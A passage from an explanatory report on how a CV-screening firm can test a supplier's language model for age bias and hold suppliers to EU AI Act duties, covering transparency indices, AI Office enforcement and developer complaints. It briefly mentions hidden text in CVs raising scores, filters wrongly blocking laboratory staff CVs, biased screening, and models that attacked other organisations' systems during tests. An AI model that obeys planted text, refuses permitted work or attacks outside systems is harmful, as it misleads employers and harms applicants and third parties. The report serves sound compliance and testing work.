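where *d* is the share of pairs in which the tool shortlists only one version and *m* is the margin of error the firm wants. In a trial of 200 pairs, the tool shortlisted only one version in 20, so *d* is 0.10. For a margin of 2 points, the firm needs 960 pairs, or 1,920 CVs, which it rounds up to 1,000 pairs. If it compared two separate groups of applicants, with a fifth of them shortlisted, it would need more than 6,000 CVs, because differences in qualifications would obscure the effect of age.

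| | Older version shortlisted | Older version rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger version shortlisted | 140 | 85 | 225 |
| Younger version rejected | 35 | 740 | 775 |
| Total | 175 | 825 | 1,000 |

The gap is (85 − 35) / 1,000, or 5 percentage points. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(85 + 35 − (85 − 35)² / 1,000) / 1,000

or about 2.1 points, so the true gap is probably between 2.9 and 7.1 points. The tool fails the firm's test.

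The older versions scored only 1.8 points out of 100 lower on average, but they got 22% fewer places on the shortlist because so many applicants score close to the cut-off. A supplier or developer that reports only the gap in average scores can make a serious problem look small.

The firm now removes graduation years before passing a CV to the model. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes software that strips out personal details, but it also cites an Amazon tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Removing names would not have fixed that tool. A CV can also indicate age without graduation years. In Germany, for example, a *Diplom* suggests that the applicant is older, because most universities have replaced it with bachelor's and master's degrees.

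In the retest, the older applicants therefore have a *Diplom* and the younger ones an equivalent master's. The firm also increases the number of pairs to 4,000. With 1,000, the margin of 2 points is so close to the limit of 3 that a perfectly fair tool would fail the firm's rule about 30% of the time. The tool shortlists only the younger version in 216 pairs and only the older in 184. The gap is 0.8 points with a margin of 1.0, and their sum is below 3, so the tool passes.

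### What to do when information is missing

If the firm can't get a fact from its supplier, it can run its own tests to compensate, narrow what the tool does, change supplier, or not launch. Its choice depends on whether a test would reveal a fault, whether a recruiter would notice it, and whether the missing fact could change without warning.

| What the firm can't find out | Decision | Reason |
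|---|---|---|
| Whether the supplier tested for age bias | Test around it | The bias shows in the scores |
| How well the model reads Portuguese CVs | Narrow the use | The firm has only 60 such CVs, too few for a useful test |
| How often the filters block laboratory staff | Test around it | The firm can count refusals, and a recruiter can read the blocked CVs |
| Whether the model will stay the same during a vacancy | Change supplier | Its signed test reports could describe a model that no longer runs |
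| Why the model gave an applicant a particular score | Narrow the use | No supplier can give a reliable answer |

To narrow the tool's use, the firm has to change the software as well as the instructions. If employers in Portugal can still upload CVs, telling them not to won't protect applicants. The tool should detect CVs written in Portuguese and send them to a recruiter.

The last row is the most serious, because Article 86 gives some applicants a right to an explanation. Punzi and colleagues note that the employer must be able to describe the main elements of a decision, which it can't do if the firm doesn't know them. The firm could solve much of this by using the model only to extract facts, such as years of relevant work and required licences, and having ordinary software add up points by a rule that the employer can read. A recruiter could check each fact against the CV. The tool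 would lose the model's ability to recognise an unusual career, and a badly chosen rule could still penalise people who took time off to raise children, but anyone who read the rule could see the penalty.

The tool would probably remain high-risk after this change, since Annex III covers software that analyses applications.

Changing supplier is expensive because the firm would have to repeat its tests, and the new supplier might disclose no more than the old one. An open model with downloaded weights would at least stay the same. The firm should not launch the tool if the remaining fault could seriously harm applicants and neither tests nor recruiters would catch it. For example, if hidden text still raises scores after every fix, and the supplier won't say which kinds of document are vulnerable, the firm should keep the tool off the market or at least remove the ranking. Otherwise, employers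 would be rewarding applicants who cheat.

### Can developers test enough for themselves?

Suppliers can make a strong case that the firm doesn't need their help, since it can test the finished tool itself. Compliance with the Act depends on the tool, and a supplier's results come from different instructions and documents. New York City also requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. No document from the supplier could replace the matched-CV test.

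The firm would struggle to know where to look for bias. Suppose it checks six characteristics, such as age and sex, in two languages and five kinds of job. That makes 60 tests. At 4,000 pairs of CVs per test, the firm would need 480,000 scores, and it would also have to write the CVs. Even if the tool had no bias at all, about three of the 60 tests would show a statistically significant gap by chance. The firm would have to repeat the tests for each new version of the model.

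Gao and colleagues found that models which favoured typically Black names also tended to favour women's names, so a firm that finds one of these gaps should look for the other. A supplier that had tested for age could have told the firm to start with age, but the firm would still need its own test to learn how an age gap affects a shortlist.

Tests before launch cannot reveal later changes to the model or its filters, so the firm will still depend on the supplier to announce them.

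## Checking whether suppliers deliver

The CV-screening firm can check its own supplier by reading the documents it receives and tracking how long the supplier takes to answer its questions. Checking whether suppliers in general meet their duties is harder, because they give developers most of the required information in confidence. Researchers have therefore scored what suppliers publish, and since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand the unpublished information.

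### What suppliers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023, scores companies out of 100 on whether they disclose facts such as the languages in their training data or the energy they used for training. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 sent reports on their own practices. The researchers gathered information on the other six, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, with the help of AI agents whose findings they checked by hand.

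The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78, and the other ten companies averaged about 30. Companies disclosed least about the data and computation they used for training, how people use their models and how the models affect the economy.

| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average | Highest |
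|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers' search of public sources | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports from the companies | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, researchers' search for six | 41 | 95 |

These averages are a poor guide to the trend. Much of the rise in 2024 came from the new method, which let companies include previously unpublished facts in their reports. The 2025 edition then changed many of the indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Mistral's score fell 37 points, which may be partly because it sent a report in 2024 but not in 2025.

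Some of the decline was real, however. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computation, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not, although it was still one of the three most open companies.

For their *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov and colleagues used software to search the public web for documentation on 50 models, then had three language models vote on how fully it covered each subject. This cost less than $3 in total. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most suppliers scored below 60%. The largest gaps were in documentation of tests for deception, invented facts and child safety. On invented facts, the 50 models together lost 124 of a possible 200 points.

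xAI thus came last in one study and near the top in the other. The Atlas gives 45% of its marks to safety tests and severe risks such as weapons, and only 5% to hardware, software and energy. The index has 34 indicators for the resources that go into a model, including data and computation. Neither score is designed for a company that sells recruitment software. In the Atlas, invented facts, bias, flattery, resistance to attack and red-team results together carry 12% of the marks, and the list has no separate item for general limitations. The automated judges also can't tell whether a detailed account is true.

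In a study published in November 2026, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched about 4.2 million documentation cards on Hugging Face for mentions of the AI Act and found 1,394, or 0.033%. Two coders sorted the results into categories and agreed on about 96% of their labels. In 81% of these cards, the owner claimed to comply or stated who was responsible for complying, often in a sentence or two. Owners rarely explained how they had complied.

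The 0.033% figure is weak evidence of how many suppliers break the law. More than half of the cards belonged to datasets and demonstration apps, and many of the models probably fall outside Article 53 or qualify for the open-source exemption. A supplier can also document its model properly without naming the Act. The study is more useful for judging the quality of compliance statements.

### Could suppliers be sharing more in private?

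Suppliers can reasonably object that these studies measure only published information, when the law lets them inform developers in confidence. A supplier that sent every customer excellent documentation but published nothing would score close to zero. A supplier could also score well by publishing a long system card, even if it ignored its customers' questions. None of the three studies involved asking developers what they had received.

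The 2024 edition of the index gives the objection some support. When the researchers asked for reports, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. They evidently knew much more than they had made public, and since they were willing to publish it when asked, it can't all have been sensitive.

Other evidence suggests that private documents don't fill the gap. The Code's Model Documentation Form has no row for test results or limitations, so developers would learn little that the studies missed even from a fully completed copy. Suppliers that sell mainly to businesses have the strongest reason to brief customers privately, yet Wan and colleagues found that they also publish more than other suppliers. The three highest scorers were all such companies.

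Larger suppliers had also been hesitant to share information with the EU AI Office, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming, an Office official said in March (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The Office could not yet compel suppliers to answer, so they may have become more open since. But the Office has to protect trade secrets, so fear of publicity is a weak explanation for withholding information from it.

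The objection doesn't apply to the training-data summary, which the law requires suppliers to publish. When the AI Accountability Lab can't find a model's summary, the lab may have overlooked it, but a private copy would not meet the requirement.

### What the AI Office can do

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on foundation models. It can demand documents, test models, order a supplier to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage sets the limit for any supplier with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

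The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. When the Commission tests a model, it can ask for access to the source code and weights as well as the API. It can also make the supplier switch off logs that would record the testers' activity. Before imposing a fine, it must send the supplier its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. If a model poses an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep it off the market before opening formal proceedings.

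In its guidance on suppliers of the most advanced models, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says it may use its powers where these are not sufficient. That is a reasonable way to introduce new rules, especially as its AI Office has about 140 staff, of whom 40 work on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). But developers don't see what a supplier promises in these talks, so they can't tell whether it kept its promises.

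### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August, but published accounts give different dates. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date fits the other evidence. On 26 August, Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies had been sent requests, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* said that the Commission had first used its powers that week. The later date is probably when the requests were announced, since Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, wrote about them on LinkedIn that weekend.

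Accounts also differ on whether suppliers had to answer. Mätzler, whose firm represents suppliers, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". That sounds voluntary, and according to Mondaq, a company may ignore a "simple" request about certain finished AI systems that the Office supervises.

Foundation models come under a different provision, Article 91. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the supplier "shall supply the information requested", and every request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The article does not provide for voluntary requests, so the August requests were binding, whatever their title, unless the Office relied on some other legal basis. Virkkunen had said beforehand that requests would become mandatory from August.

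According to Mondaq, some of the requests asked about safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Others asked companies that had published no detailed training-data summary and had not taken part in the informal talks to provide the summary and explain how they respect copyright. Mondaq puts this second group alone at more than 30 companies. But the Commission, as quoted in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), said more than 30 companies received requests, so it is safer to treat that figure as the total.

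The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had attacked other organisations' systems during tests. By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48. The Commission stressed that the requests did not establish any breach. Some of the missing summaries may not be overdue, because models that went on sale before August 2025 have another year.

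None of these accounts mentions a fine or formal proceedings against a supplier of foundation models, or any question about the information that suppliers owe developers. Mätzler infers from the requests that the Office expects suppliers to have drafted their documentation by now, and Article 91 lets the Office ask for the developers' package too. But so far the public record shows enforcement on safety, copyright and training data, and developers can't yet tell how strictly the Office will read Article 53(1)(b).

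### A developer's right to complain

A developer that receives poor documentation should first find out whether its supplier signed the Code of Practice. Arab48 reports that the Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral as signatories. Signatories have promised to answer questions within 14 days, which gives the developer a deadline to cite.

If the supplier doesn't respond, developers have the right to complain under Article 89(2) of the Act. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes the special route for complaints about alleged breaches of Articles 53 to 55. Developers must use this route because the Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, which is open to everyone, doesn't accept such cases. People who work with suppliers can report violations securely through a separate tool.

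A complaint must give reasons and cover the points listed in Article 89. The table compares an invented complaint that an official could easily dismiss with a stronger one from the screening firm.

| What the complaint must contain | Weak | Stronger |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's point of contact | The supplier's name | The address it publishes for developers |
| The facts | The documentation is poor. | On 1 March we asked whether the model makes more mistakes with German CVs than English ones. We sent a reminder on 16 March. On 20 March we received a link to the usage policy. |
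| The provisions concerned | The AI Act | Article 53(1)(b), on the model's capabilities and limitations |
| Why the supplier broke them | We could not get the model to work well. | The documentation describes no weakness in any language, so it can't give us a good understanding of the model's limitations. |
| Other relevant information | None | Dated copies of every document, and our own tests, with errors in 4% of English CVs and 10% of German ones |

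The stronger complaint relies on the supplier's duty to explain the model's limitations rather than on the firm's high-risk duties, which haven't started yet. The firm's test results also show that the missing information matters in practice.

The complaint would fail, at least for now, if the supplier released the model before August 2025 or qualifies for the open-source exemption. The firm also can't use this route to complain that a supplier refuses to sign the written agreement on high-risk systems, because that duty comes from Article 25.

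A complaint decides nothing by itself, but a well-supported one can lead the Office to open an inquiry and demand documents, according to Mondaq. If the Commission opens proceedings because of a complaint and later wants to drop them, it must first hear the developer's views. The European Commission regulation does not provide for this hearing if the Commission never opens proceedings.

Small developers may worry about how the supplier will react if they complain. The AI Office promises to treat the information confidentially, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But if a case reaches the stage of preliminary findings, the supplier's outside lawyers can normally read the whole file, though they are not allowed to share it with the supplier. The supplier may also recognise the customer from the facts. Several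 developers with the same problem could make themselves harder to identify by complaining at about the same time.

None of the sources cited here mentions a complaint from a developer, but this is weak evidence that none has complained, because the complaint channel is confidential and opened only in the summer of 2026. Public complaints have not worked well. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 15 discussions on Hugging Face that alleged breaches of the Act. One person started ten of them, and other users reported that person for spam in three cases.

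### Signs of empty compliance

Developers can spot documentation that exists mainly for show, even without an index or a regulator. Most of the checks in this table take a few minutes, but each sign can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | How to check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier claims to comply with the Act but links to no documents | Look for the training-data summary, copyright policy and contact address | It gives some documents only to customers, though never the summary |
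| The supplier says the Act doesn't cover its model because training took fewer than 10²³ operations | Read the Commission's guidelines, which give this figure only as an indication | The model may really be too narrow to count |
| The supplier calls its model open source to explain missing documents | See whether the licence forbids commercial use or charges large users | The licence forbids only serious misuse |
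| The terms make customers responsible for compliance but include no test results | Search all the documents for an error rate | The supplier sends results on request |
| The limitations would fit any model | Put a rival's name in place of the supplier's and see whether every sentence is still true | None that helps the developer |
| The model has changed but its documentation has not | Compare the new files with saved copies | The change affected nothing in them |
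| A fact in last year's documents is missing from this year's | Compare the two sets side by side | The fact no longer applies |
| Nobody answers questions | Send one narrow question and wait 14 days | The question went to the wrong address |

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues quote a real card whose owner treated the 10²³ figure as a threshold in the Act, although the Act's definition of a foundation model contains no computing threshold. Owners also shifted responsibility to users in a single sentence, and the researchers suggest that such statements at least point to supporting documents.

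Mamirov and colleagues observe that suppliers rarely revise a model's documentation after major updates. The screening firm could check the documentation whenever its supplier announces a new version. If the supplier says that the model now handles long documents better but the limitations page still gives the old error rate, the firm should ask whether that rate still applies and record the date of the answer.

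Asking suppliers a question is the most informative check, because it tests how they respond to developers in private, which the indices don't measure. The screening firm could ask every supplier on its shortlist how often its model invents a qualification that a CV doesn't mention. The firm would learn more from a supplier that replies "we have not tested this" within a week than from one that sends a 300-page system card after a month.
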